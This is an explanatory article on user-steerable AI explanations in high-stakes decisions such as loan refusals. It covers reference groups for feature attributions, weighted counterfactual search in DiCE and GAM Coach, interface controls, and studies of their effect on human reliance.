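# User control over how AI explanations are generated: interface design and its effect on reliance in high-stakes decisions

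## What does it mean for a user to steer an explanation?

Explanation steering means influencing how software generates an explanation of an AI model's output, without changing the model. It is part of explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops ways to show people why a model produced a particular output. In most explainable systems, the designers choose the explanation method, its settings and what appears on the screen. Steering lets the person who has to act on the explanation make some of those choices.

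User control over explanations matters most where errors have serious consequences and a person still makes the decision. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement in healthcare, finance and criminal justice, in which the AI makes a prediction or recommendation and a person can follow or ignore it.

A user steers an explanation by changing how the software generates it. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan and the loan officer sees two reasons: low income and a short time in the current job. The officer might want to know whether the reasons would be the same if the applicant were compared with people who only just got a loan, or what the applicant could change other than time in the job, which can't be sped up. With a fixed explanation, the officer sees only the original two reasons. An officer who can steer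 the explanation can choose another comparison group or rule out changes to time in the job, and the software then computes a new explanation of the same recommendation by the same model.

Such explanations commonly take one of two forms. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature (an item of data such as income or debt) pushed the prediction up or down. In the loan example, income took 20 points off the applicant's score, time in the job took off 15, and low debt added 5. A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of telling an applicant that earning $5,000 more would have secured the loan. To find such a change, the software searches for the most similar hypothetical applicant whom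 the model would approve. Counterfactuals are therefore well suited to recourse, the steps a person can take to get a different decision next time.

### The choices inside an explanation

Neither form of explanation can be read directly from the model. An attribution needs a reference case, because a feature can raise or lower a score only relative to something. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses f(x) for the number the model computes from an applicant's data x. The attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature, and many methods make these add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the reference case.

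Suppose the applicant scores 40 and the average applicant scores 70. The attribution above (−20, −15 and +5) accounts for the gap of 30 points. If the reference is instead the applicants who only just passed, and their average is 55, income might account for −5, time in the job still for −15 and debt still for +5, which makes up the new gap of 15. The main reason for the refusal has moved from income to time in the job, though the applicant and the model have not changed. These numbers are invented, but lenders do have to choose a reference group. US law requires them to give rejected applicants reasons, and Barocas and colleagues point out that the official commentary on one of the rules, Regulation B, suggests both comparison groups. It is unclear whether firms use either.

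Counterfactuals depend on a different choice, the exchange rate between features. Suppose that either earning $8,000 more a year or spending one more year in the job would turn this refusal into an approval. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year of work, and a competitor whose data make it $10,000. At $5,000, the raise counts as 1.6 years, so the software picks time in the job as the smaller change. At $10,000, the raise counts as 0.8 years, so the software picks income. Neither rate necessarily reflects how hard it would be for this applicant to get a raise or wait a year.

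Someone also has to decide which features an explanation may mention and how detailed it is. In practice, US credit notices give at most four reasons, however many features the model uses. A generation parameter is any setting of the explanation method, such as the comparison case, a feature's weight or an excluded feature.

The choice of attribution method has a large effect on the explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features identically. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, explains that a single method can also produce conflicting explanations when its settings vary, especially the reference. Sarpong and Commey conclude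 that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually means asking which mathematical properties one prefers.

If that is so, the designer's default can't be considered neutral, which is a fair argument for letting users change it but a weaker one for expecting them to choose well. One reference group may suit the officer's question far better than another, and an officer who has never heard of reference groups may pick the wrong one.

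### Who sets the parameters

The locus of control is whoever sets the parameters for generating an explanation: the designer, the system or the user. In a tool for loan officers, designer control means that every officer gets explanations made with the same settings. Under system control, the software varies the settings, either at random or based on what it has recorded about the officer. Under user control, the officer chooses them. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, built all three versions of one interface, with the same model and the same method of generating counterfactuals. Their design shows that the locus of control can vary by itself, so an experiment can separate the effect of having control from the effect of seeing varied explanations.

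Who controls the settings is also a question of power. Barocas and colleagues consider a loan that could come at several interest rates, where the lender must choose which rate a counterfactual explanation targets. The lender could let the applicant name a rate, choose the one it thinks is right for the applicant, or choose the one that earns it the most. Without standards or a way for users to have a say, the lender makes this choice alone.

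To choose the right settings without asking the user, the software would need to know, for example, that an applicant is about to have a child, could easily change jobs, or is saving to go back to school. Barocas and colleagues regard collecting such facts as a privacy disaster that also undermines the autonomy the explanation was supposed to serve. Asking the user avoids some of these problems, but people cannot always put all their constraints into words. A tool that lets them explore freely may also eventually reveal the model, which gives lenders a reason not to offer such a tool.

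### What steering leaves alone

If an officer excludes time in the job from an explanation, the model still uses it and the refusal stands. Changing the model would mean retraining it, correcting its training data or adjusting its weights, after which it might approve this applicant and refuse others. Data scientists or other experts usually do this work, which is called interactive machine learning.

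Users may not distinguish between changing an explanation and changing the algorithm behind it. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about mock-ups of decision-support screens and found that the participants did not distinguish between the algorithm, its explanations and the rest of the interface. The mock-ups were not interactive, so no participant steered an explanation. Still, an officer might move a slider marked "time in job" to zero and come away believing that the refusal no longer depends on time in job.

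Overriding the output is also different from steering the explanation. In an example from Mansi and colleagues, the AI recommends 30 mg of penicillin and the doctor prescribes 50 mg. The recommendation is the AI's output, and the prescription is the doctor's decision. Similarly, a loan officer can override the model's recommendation to deny a loan by granting it, whether or not they steered the explanation first. Steering may lead the officer to override the model or to accept its recommendation.

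A user steers an explanation by changing how it is computed, rather than only how it is displayed. Kölmel and colleagues define interactive XAI more broadly, as letting people customize the computation of an explanation, its presentation, or both. *X-SYS* (2026), a reference design for the software behind such interfaces, also counts comparing the explanations of different cases as "interactive explanation". Sorting the reasons alphabetically or hiding the last six of ten is not steering, because the scores stay the same. Asking for a counterfactual that changes only one feature is steering, even though it looks like a similar request for brevity, because the software has to search again under a new constraint and may return a different feature. Controls range from sliders to chat, and some are hard to classify as changing either the computation or the display.

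### The officer and the applicant

So far the user has been the loan officer, but the applicant has more to lose. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) separates the needs of decision makers, such as the officer, from those of decision subjects, such as the applicant. The officer needs to judge whether the refusal is sound, while the applicant needs to know how to get a different answer or whether there are grounds to contest this one. The same distinction applies to doctors and patients. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for combining explanation methods, identifies developers as another audience, with questions about data quality and the model's structure.

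A setting that helps with one of these purposes can defeat another. For an applicant who wants a loan next year, it makes sense to exclude features that cannot change. But Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual built from easy changes may conceal that the decision depended largely on an immutable characteristic such as race. An officer checking for discrimination, or an applicant considering a complaint, needs to see the features that the recourse setting hides.

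Designers tend to start with the needs of the professional using the system. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) uses the example of a hospital alert that flags a high-risk patient, and observes that an explanation designed around the clinician risks shutting out the patient, whom the decision affects most. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the EU's AI Act allows people significantly affected by decisions involving certain high-risk AI systems to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation using the system.

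An explanation is useful to the loan officer only if it improves the officer's decision. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong. For example, the AI might recommend refusing an applicant whose file shows only six months with an employer, when the applicant has worked there for ten years and the firm recently changed its name. An officer who accepts that recommendation is overrelying. Underreliance is rejecting the AI when it is right, such as when an officer grants a loan to a likeable applicant who the model correctly predicted would default. Calibrated reliance, which many researchers call appropriate reliance, is following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

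Steering could plausibly push an officer in either direction. Suppose the officer rules out changes to time in the job and finds that only an enormous raise would now secure the loan. This strongly suggests that the six months of employment recorded in the file were the main reason for the refusal, which gives the officer a reason to check that figure. But an officer who already likes the applicant could use the same control to exclude one unfavorable feature after another until the case for refusal looks weak.

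### Where the idea comes from

One source is research on how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and argues that XAI had largely ignored them. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. They expect one or two causes chosen from many, and they get explanations through conversation, in which the explainer adapts to what the listener already seems to believe. In Miller's running example, software that sorts pictures of small creatures has labelled one a spider, and a person asks why it is not a beetle. The useful answer is that it has eight legs and beetles have six. If the person had asked why it was not some other eight-legged creature, the number of legs would not have explained the label.

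In the loan case, "why refused instead of approved?" and "why refused instead of offered a smaller loan?" may have different answers, and only the person asking knows which one they want. This is a good reason to let users choose the comparison, but a weaker reason to give them a panel of feature weights. In the conversations Miller describes, the explainer chooses what to include and the listener steers by asking again, whereas a panel of weights leaves that choice to the listener.

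The other source is explanatory debugging, which *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) identifies as the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive machine learning. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype that looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders. It shows which words led it to put a message in the hockey folder and how much each one counted. If a word is misleading, the user can remove it or change its importance, and the program re-sorts the mail. Its designers wanted explanations to be truthful and complete without overwhelming users, and corrections to be easy to reverse and always take effect.

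Steering uses the same gesture and much of the same advice, but to different effect. An email user who lowers the importance of a word changes where messages go, while a loan officer who lowers the importance of a feature changes only the account of a decision the model has already made. Kulesza and colleagues could also give users a clear reason to bother with an explanation, because they used it to fix the program. The rewards of steering are better understanding and perhaps a better decision, both of which are harder to notice.

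In *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, Adenuga and Dodge (2023) tried to describe in general terms how explanation and control are related. In their account, agency runs from forethought to action to observing the outcome, and an explanation improves the forethought. Adenuga (2024), summarising the paper, added that the relationship runs both ways: "Explanation informs Agency while Agency tests Explanation." For example, an officer who reads that income was the main problem can act on that explanation, and can also learn how far to trust it by changing the comparison group and seeing whether income remains the main problem.

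The paper uses case studies and thought experiments, so its claims are best treated as hypotheses. One is that controls suit "tinkerers", people who learn by trying things out, better than people who learn by following a process. Another is that the first few controls increase a user's agency, but adding more eventually overwhelms the user, and agency levels off or even falls. Adenuga and Dodge draw this as a curve, but it is not based on data. They also consider illusory controls, like the close-door button in a lift, which respond to the user but change nothing in the system. They would allow these only in low-stakes settings and alongside real control. They cite a study of social media by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. A loan officer's satisfaction with a panel of sliders is therefore poor evidence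 that the sliders help.

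## Which interface controls let users steer?

The table below orders seven kinds of control by how much influence they give the user. The order is approximate because designers can restrict or expand what each one does. For example, a chat window that answers only three questions gives an officer less control than a panel that exposes every setting of the explanation method.

| Control | What the user decides | What the designer still decides | Skill it demands |
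|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explanation | Whether and when to see one | Everything in it | Noticing that something needs explaining |
| Choosing its type or detail | Which method or format to use, and how much to show | Which options exist and how the software computes each one | Knowing which type answers which question |
| Changing generation parameters | Feature weights, exclusions, the comparison case | Which settings users can reach, their ranges and their defaults | Understanding what a setting does to the result |
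| Editing the case | Which values to change, and by how much | Which features users can edit, and whether impossible combinations go through | Choosing edits that are realistic and informative |
| Asking free questions | The question and its wording | Which questions the software can answer, and by what method | Knowing what to ask, and noticing an answer to some other question |
| Supplying criteria | What counts as relevant to the decision | How the software turns criteria into explanations | Having sound criteria and being able to state them |
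| Naming the hypothesis | Which answer to test | What counts as evidence and how to score it | Enough expertise to think of plausible answers |

Some of these controls don't, strictly speaking, let users steer how an explanation is generated. A "Why?" button only reveals an explanation whose settings the designer has already chosen, and editing the case produces a prediction about a different, hypothetical applicant. But interfaces often combine these controls with ones that do allow steering, and researchers tend to study them all together as "interactive explanations". Many studies give users no control at all. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user studies, counted 86 explanation set-ups, 42 of them static.

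### Asking for an explanation and choosing its type

An on-demand explanation appears only when the user asks for it. *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz's review of explanation interfaces, describes a recommender by Millecamp and colleagues with a "Why?" button next to each recommendation. Clicking it brings up a bar chart, and another click brings up a scatter plot that compares several recommendations. Using the button takes almost no skill, but the user has to suspect that something needs explaining, so an officer who wrongly trusts a recommendation to refuse a loan may never click it.

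Choosing the type of explanation asks for more. Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch (2025), in *IXAII*, built a prototype that puts four widely used methods behind one set of tabs:

- LIME fits a simple model to the AI's behavior around one case and uses it to estimate each feature's influence.
- SHAP divides the prediction among the features, so that their scores add up.
- Anchors finds an if-then rule that is enough to secure the prediction in nearly all similar cases.
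- DiCE generates several different counterfactuals.

IXAII has a built-in guide that matches explanation methods to users' questions, such as why the model gave this output and not another, what would happen if the inputs changed, or which inputs would produce a desired output. Users can also switch between text, formal rules, tables and charts. The interface recommends a view for each of five groups: developers, users, businesses, regulators and people affected by the decision. Users choose their own view, but the designers decided in advance what each group is likely to find relevant. Speckmann and colleagues based the interface on nine design features, none of which lets a user set a method's reference case or reweight its input features. A user who distrusts one attribution can compare it with another method's, but can't ask for the same attribution with a different reference case.

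Speckmann and colleagues interviewed seven people who had tried the prototype: three experts with doctorates in information systems and four lay users with at most a year's experience of machine learning. Feedback was very positive overall. One lay user with no prior knowledge answered most of the exercise questions alone, and another found the guide and the plain names for the methods helpful. One expert thought lay users would need more context, and two wanted more tools for developers to explore the data.

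The study by Speckmann and colleagues is reasonable evidence that beginners can navigate four explanation methods, but it doesn't show whether having the choice improves decisions. The prototype explained a model that classifies iris flowers from four measurements, and the researchers did not compare it with a fixed explanation or measure whether people followed wrong predictions. The views designed for regulators and affected people have not been tested with either group.

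Users can also ask for a level of detail in their own words. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) describes software that explains automatic controllers. The user types a request, and an agent built on a language model interprets it and selects the level of explanation and the tools to produce it. Another agent turns the resulting scores and rules into a readable report. The user doesn't need to know the technical options, but gives up some control because the agent chooses among them.

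### Changing the settings and editing the case

Control over generation parameters lets the officer exclude a feature, specify how hard it would be to change, or limit the size of the change. GAM Coach, a tool that helps people refused a loan look for recourse, has these controls. Some evidence suggests that one set of weights does not fit everybody. In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants often disagreed with the researchers' fixed feature weights. The researchers then interviewed 43 people to examine whether each person has their own weights and their own limit on how much each feature can change before they reject the suggestion.

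*ReasonX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) gives users the most control over the settings. Users can enter linear constraints, such as "income may rise by at most $5,000", and the tool returns only explanations that satisfy them. They can also leave parts of the case blank. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room temperature plus the heat added by a heater. If the room is at −10 °C and the heater's setting is unknown, ReasonX shows that the prediction is "liquid" whenever the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. An officer could similarly leave an applicant's income blank and ask which incomes the model would accept. The answer is also expressed as constraints, so the user can build the next question on it.

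This freedom has two drawbacks. State and colleagues designed the interface for machine-learning developers, and it requires users to write constraints in Python, which few loan officers do. ReasonX also reasons over a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no splits. If the bank uses another kind of model, ReasonX has to explain a tree that approximates it, and the accuracy of its answers depends on how closely the tree matches the bank's model.

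A comparison by State and colleagues suggests that many explanation methods already have settings that users are given no way to change. Of the 17 methods for tabular data that they list, including their own, 11 can take constraints into account, but only three are interactive.

A what-if tool leaves the settings alone and lets the user edit the input and see the new prediction. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, compared this kind of control with milder ones. They showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds in photos. The explanations were heatmaps, bar charts of concepts such as "wings", or image regions that the model had learned to look for. Each kind came in four versions:

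- a static version;
- a version with a slider that hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance;
- a version that named or located a part of the bird when the participant hovered over it;
- a version with six drop-down menus for editing the bird, for example by turning a red wing blue, after which the explanation and prediction updated if the edit affected them.

Six menus with two options each allow 64 different birds. Half of the 24 participants found the editing overwhelming, and 11 struggled to work out which edit had caused which change. Yet 20 found it useful for understanding how the model reasons in general, and six used it to clear up their confusion about a static chart. Overall, participants preferred the hover labels to both the static version and the editable one. Hovering involves no steering because it leaves the explanation unchanged, while editing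 came closest to steering.

Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions. They had only about two minutes with each explanation, and the task was to name the most and least important parts of the bird, so the study can't show whether editing would help someone catch a wrong prediction. Panigrahi and colleagues worry that people might instead keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believe.

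Editing also lets users create cases that could not exist. An officer might give a 25-year-old applicant 20 years in the same job, and the model would still return a score. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) raises this problem for its own interactive system and notes that mental effort grows as more features become editable. It suggests highlighting the most influential features to guide users, but leaves open how to filter out implausible combinations without restricting users' freedom.

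Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, try to keep cases realistic by generating them with a second model. Their system, LAPEX, displays an image classifier's training data as a map. Users can move between two known images, and LAPEX generates the images in between and shows how the classifier labels them. In a study of 16 computer scientists, participants were substantially better at counterfactual reasoning with LAPEX than with a static map, although the static map sometimes showed more clearly where one class ended and the next began. Images generated between known images are likely to be realistic, but those generated beyond them may not resemble real data at all.

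### Questions, criteria and hypotheses

Users get a conversational explanation by asking questions in a chat interface. The officer no longer has to find the right menu, but the software still has to pick a method that can answer the question. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) addresses users who draw conclusions that the explanation on the screen can't support. For example, an officer might read an attribution as a guide to what the applicant should change. The system answers questions in a chat pane and, when necessary, adds a complementary explanation of a different kind. The original stays visible so that the system can point out why it didn't support the user's conclusion.

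Users can also supply criteria, such as the features they consider relevant to a decision, and get explanations built from them. This is called self-input. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested it by having participants judge reviews as positive or negative. Self-input requires users to have good criteria, which is a problem if they rely on the AI because they don't know what to look for.

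The controls described so far all leave the AI's recommendation in place. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes removing it, which would keep users from following it blindly. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the user names a possible answer and the software presents evidence for and against it. A loan officer might propose that the applicant will repay, read the evidence on both sides, and then do the same for default. Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, and that existing explanations mostly defend that answer.

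Miller recommends this approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently and leave time for thought. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025), which uses Miller's framework to interpret a hospital project, adds that the approach takes more mental effort and is less suited to quick decisions. Users can still rely too much on the AI when it gives no recommendation, because the software still chooses and weighs the evidence, and one-sided evidence can mislead an officer as a wrong recommendation can.

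How much control the user gains depends on where the hypotheses come from. In *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), which uses skin cancer diagnosis as its example, the user can propose hypotheses that the AI takes into account. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), the system may generate a ranked list of diagnoses, which the paper treats as the system's preferences, not a final decision. A busy doctor might not make that distinction, since the top diagnosis looks very much like a recommendation.

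Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the effect of withholding the AI's recommendation. They asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a theme. One group had no AI. Three groups got a recommendation, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore evidence but got no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

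Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The group that explored evidence without a recommendation was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group that saw only a recommendation. The groups also differed in how much evidence they needed before saying the theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)], which is higher when people require more evidence. H is the proportion of real themes that people accepted, F is the proportion of false themes they accepted, and Z converts a proportion into standard-deviation units.

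Compared with people who had no AI, c was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation, 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation, and 0.21 lower for those who saw a recommendation and had tools to explore alternatives. When people had the tools without a recommendation, the difference was 0.09 and not statistically significant. The tools therefore did not cancel the effect of showing a recommendation.

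The baseline threshold in this study was strict (c = 1.16). Lowering it means missing fewer real themes but accepting more false ones, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is. Participants judged a theme that the researchers had supplied, so the experiment tested Miller's case for withholding recommendations more than the case for letting users name the hypothesis.

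### What the reviews found

Chromik and Butz analyzed 91 publications from a December 2020 search of a computer-science library. They grouped the publications into seven categories by their idea of what interaction is for, ranging from transmitting one complete explanation to working with an AI as a partner. Their category "interaction as control" is likely to confuse readers, because it covers interfaces for changing the model until it behaves as the user wants. Steering explanations is closer to what they call "dialogue", in which the user requests one explanation after another.

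Chromik and Butz drew four design principles from patterns they observed in existing interfaces: add plain language to charts, let users follow up on a first explanation, offer several kinds of explanation, and adapt explanations to the user's knowledge and situation. No publication in their sample combined all four.

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) is the main review of evidence about the effects of interactive explanations. It covers 48 studies in which people tried such explanations, and groups the techniques by their role in the mental process of explaining. Selective techniques let the user pick what to look at, for example by applying a filter or choosing a type of explanation. Mutable techniques let the user change parameters or edit the case and see what happens. Dialogic techniques involve a back-and-forth, as when the user asks questions.

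Bertrand and colleagues found that interactive explanations improved perceived usefulness and the joint performance of the human and AI, but made people take longer. Results on cognitive load and overconfidence conflicted. Better joint performance doesn't necessarily mean calibrated reliance. Suppose a loan officer working alone gets 80 of 100 decisions right and the AI gets 90 right. An officer who accepts every AI recommendation improves from 80 to 90 but accepts all ten of the AI's errors. The extra time could also explain some of the improvement, since people may decide better when they spend longer on a case, whether or not they control the explanation.

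The word "selective" has more than one meaning in this literature. Bertrand and colleagues use it to mean that the user selects. Lai and colleagues use it for explanations that software has filtered, giving priority to the features it predicts the recipient would consider relevant. The software can base this prediction on the recipient's own input, but in one of their experiments it used input from a panel of similar people, so the participants selected nothing themselves. A finding about one kind of selective explanation may not apply to the other.

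### Defaults, resets and progressive disclosure

Officers see the designer's default explanation before they touch any controls, and if most never open the panel, that default is the explanation most of them use. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend making the default view good enough for a first interpretation without any interaction, so that using the controls is optional. A good default protects officers who are short of time or unsure what the settings do. It also gives them less reason to explore, which is a drawback if the default uses the wrong comparison group.

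A reset button makes exploration safer because users can always return to the original case. In 61 of the 72 trials with the editable birds, Panigrahi and colleagues saw participants make one edit at a time and undo it before trying the next, in effect running controlled experiments by hand. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that interfaces could enforce this by allowing only one edit at a time, and could offer fewer options so that users can explore all of them. Limiting users to one edit would make causes easier to see, but it would also prevent users from finding out how two features act together. For example, a loan officer who can change either income or debt, but never both, won't discover that the model would approve a modest improvement in each. A reset button would keep most of the clarity of single edits while still letting users combine them.

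Progressive disclosure means showing a simple explanation first and letting the user ask for more, as with the "Why?" button that leads to a bar chart and then a scatter plot. Chromik and Butz also describe a tool by Krause and colleagues that summarizes the most influential features in a pop-up and lets data scientists drill down from there. The aim is to avoid overwhelming people. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020) reports that 15 of the 21 people who answered a question about the drawbacks of showing more explanations mentioned the risk of cognitive load.

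The designer still decides which explanations come first. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) warns that this order influences how people interpret them, and that users left to explore by themselves may never reach the information they need. An officer who sees "low income" on the first screen may stop there and miss the next screen, which shows that the model gave almost as much weight to six months in the job. A physicians' tool by Xie and colleagues, which Chromik and Butz also cite, has an "urgent" mode that shows only high-confidence explanations. Doctors choose when to use this mode, but the designer set the rule for what it leaves out.

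These controls depend on what the underlying software can do. *X-SYS* cites research that a system must respond within about a second to avoid interrupting a user's train of thought, but some explanation methods take far longer than others. SemanticLens, the paper's own system, therefore computes the slow parts in advance. *X-SYS* also calls for the software to save a history of each session, so that users can return to an earlier explanation and auditors can reconstruct which model, data and settings produced it. In a bank, this history could show that an officer had excluded four unfavorable features before granting a loan.

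## How do a user's settings change the explanation?

Software finds a counterfactual by testing changed versions of the applicant's data and looking for the approved version that differs least from the original. A user's settings can change how that difference is measured or exclude some versions from the search.

To put different features on a common scale, Kölmel and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range, the gap between its lowest and highest values, and multiply the result by a weight. The distance between the real applicant x and a changed version c is then:

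distance = Σ wᵢ × |cᵢ − xᵢ| / rangeᵢ

The sum runs over all the features, and wᵢ is the weight of feature i. Changing a feature with a high weight adds more to the sum, so the search tends to avoid it. Every weight is 1 until somebody changes it.

The software adds a penalty of 100 to any version that fails to reverse the prediction, then looks for the version with the lowest total. It keeps a pool of versions, changes some of their values at random, swaps values between them, and carries the best versions into the next round.

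This search is a modified form of DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. DiCE looks for a set of counterfactuals that reverse the prediction, stay close to the applicant on average, and differ from one another. It gives closeness a weight of 0.5 and diversity a weight of 1, and users can change these weights as well. In the DiCE documentation page *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations*, raising the closeness weight from 0.5 to 1.5 produces suggestions that are closer to the original person but more like one another.

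### A worked example

Suppose any one of three changes would reverse a loan refusal. The applicant says raising income would be very hard and using less of their credit card limit would be easy. The software converts these answers into weights of 10 and 0.5.

| Change | Range of the feature | Distance with equal weights | Applicant's weight | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $8,000 more | $100,000 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.80 |
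| Use 15 percentage points less of the card limit | 100 points | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Borrow $8,000 less | $40,000 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

The software suggests earning more when the weights are equal, but using less of the card limit when it applies the applicant's weights. The model is the same in both cases, and any of the three changes would still secure the loan.

The applicant gave two answers, but one would have been enough to change the suggestion. Marking card use as easy lowers its distance to 0.075, just below income's 0.08. Marking the loan size as easy would have had no visible effect, because its distance would fall only to 0.10. A user can't tell from a slider whether moving it will change the suggestion, since that depends on how close the alternatives are.

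Excluding a feature is stricter than giving it a high weight. At a weight of 10, the explanation could still include a change in income if every other change had a penalty above 0.80, but it never will once the applicant excludes income. For example, *DECE* (2020), a tool for exploring counterfactuals, lets users exclude a feature by locking it. The software calculates which way to adjust each feature and sets the adjustment to zero for locked ones.

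An allowed range limits how far a feature can move. If the applicant can cut card use by only 10 points, the 15-point cut is no longer available. If the effects of the changes are additive, a 10-point cut provides two-thirds of the required effect, and borrowing about $2,700 less provides the rest. This combination has a weighted distance of about 0.12, so the software selects it over borrowing $8,000 less. If the number of changed features is also capped at one, the combination is not allowed, and the software suggests borrowing $8,000 less.

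The word "weight" can mislead users. An officer might give income a high weight because it seems important, and the search would then avoid changing income. Kölmel and colleagues describe their slider inconsistently. In one passage, higher settings make a feature less likely to change, but in another, the highest setting corresponds to a weight near zero, which would make the feature more likely to change. A label such as "hard to change" would be clearer.

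The designer's choice of unit also weights the features, in a way the user doesn't see. DiCE normally divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical value lies from the median. Suppose this deviation is $10,000 for income and 25 points for card use. The $8,000 raise then has a distance of 0.8 and the 15-point cut in card use has a distance of 0.6, so the software suggests cutting card use before the applicant has changed any settings.

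This default can give strange results. In DiCE's example, which uses census data, it treats working hours as about three times harder to change than age. The documentation acknowledges that this sounds odd, since nobody can change their age, and explains that ages vary more in the data. With both weights set to 1, most of the suggestions instead push age or working hours to the extremes.

### What the setting shows and hides

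The card-use suggestion helps an applicant who can pay off a card but can't get a raise. A loan officer who sees only that suggestion might conclude that card use was the main problem, and would not learn that a modest raise would also have reversed the refusal. If the income figure in the file is wrong, the officer has one less reason to check it.

Barocas and colleagues warn that easy changes can conceal the role of race. Their warning is relevant to an example from Mothilal and colleagues, in which a model predicts reoffending to decide on bail. One counterfactual showed that a defendant would have received bail if they had been white. Mothilal and colleagues expect that in practice users or experts will lock features that can't change, which would remove this counterfactual. An interface for loan officers could avoid concealing such information by keeping the default counterfactual on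 the screen beside the one generated with the officer's settings.

Letting users change the settings also raises a question of equal treatment. Mothilal and colleagues say an interactive interface would ideally let users enter their own preferences about features. But they find it problematic to give people counterfactuals generated with different settings for distance and diversity, so they use the same two values for everyone. Even then, two applicants with identical files could get different explanations if they entered different preferences. That seems acceptable for advice about what to do next, but less so if the explanation is supposed to state why the bank refused them.

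### GAM Coach

*GAM COACH* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) is the most fully developed example of a recourse tool with these settings. It explains a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a score for each feature and for some pairs of features. A total of zero or more might mean approval, for example. The model sorts each feature's values into bins, such as incomes from $40,000 to $45,000, and gives every value in a bin the same score. This makes the list of possible moves between bins finite, and each move has a distance from the person's current value and a gain in score.

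If the applicant's total is −1.2, GAM Coach has to find the cheapest set of moves that gains at least 1.2. It does this with an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Here each unknown v is 1 if feature i moves to bin b, and 0 if it does not. Leaving out the pairs, the problem is:

minimize Σ dᵢᵦvᵢᵦ, subject to Σ gᵢᵦvᵢᵦ ≥ −S and at most one move per feature

In this formula, d is the cost of a move, g is its gain and S is the applicant's current total. When both features in a pair move, the program adds a further gain or loss.

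The user's settings fit into this program directly:

- Difficulty multiplies the cost of every move for a feature. The levels are very easy (0.1), easy (0.5), neutral (1), hard (2), very hard (10) and impossible (infinite).
- An allowed range deletes the moves that fall outside it.
- A cap limits how many of the v's can equal 1.

An "impossible" rating deletes all of the feature's moves. Wang and colleagues chose the other multipliers because those values noticeably changed the results in trials on six datasets. They did not measure how much harder people find a "very hard" change than a neutral one, so the factor of ten is a convention.

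GAM Coach produces five plans by solving the program repeatedly, blocking solutions it has already found. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary applicant who has asked for $15,000. One of the first plans is to borrow only $9,000 and make two other changes. She won't go below $12,000, she is about to move into a home she has bought, and she wants no more than two changes. After she enters these details, one new plan is to borrow about $200 less and update her home ownership to "mortgage".

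The solver is guaranteed to find the plan with the smallest change, by the chosen measure of distance, whereas a trial-and-error search may miss it. On 378 refused applications from LendingClub, an online lender, GAM Coach changed 2.2 features on average, compared with 10.3 for a genetic algorithm, which searches in much the same way as the software of Kölmel and colleagues. Even with about 120 features, GAM Coach took between half a second and three seconds to produce a plan in a web browser.

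Wang and colleagues tested GAM Coach with online workers who played the role of rejected applicants. They recruited 50 people and analyzed data from the 41 who answered at least four of eight quiz questions correctly. Each participant picked or edited a sample application, then used the tool until they found at least one plan they would be happy with. They could choose one of the original plans or change the settings and generate more.

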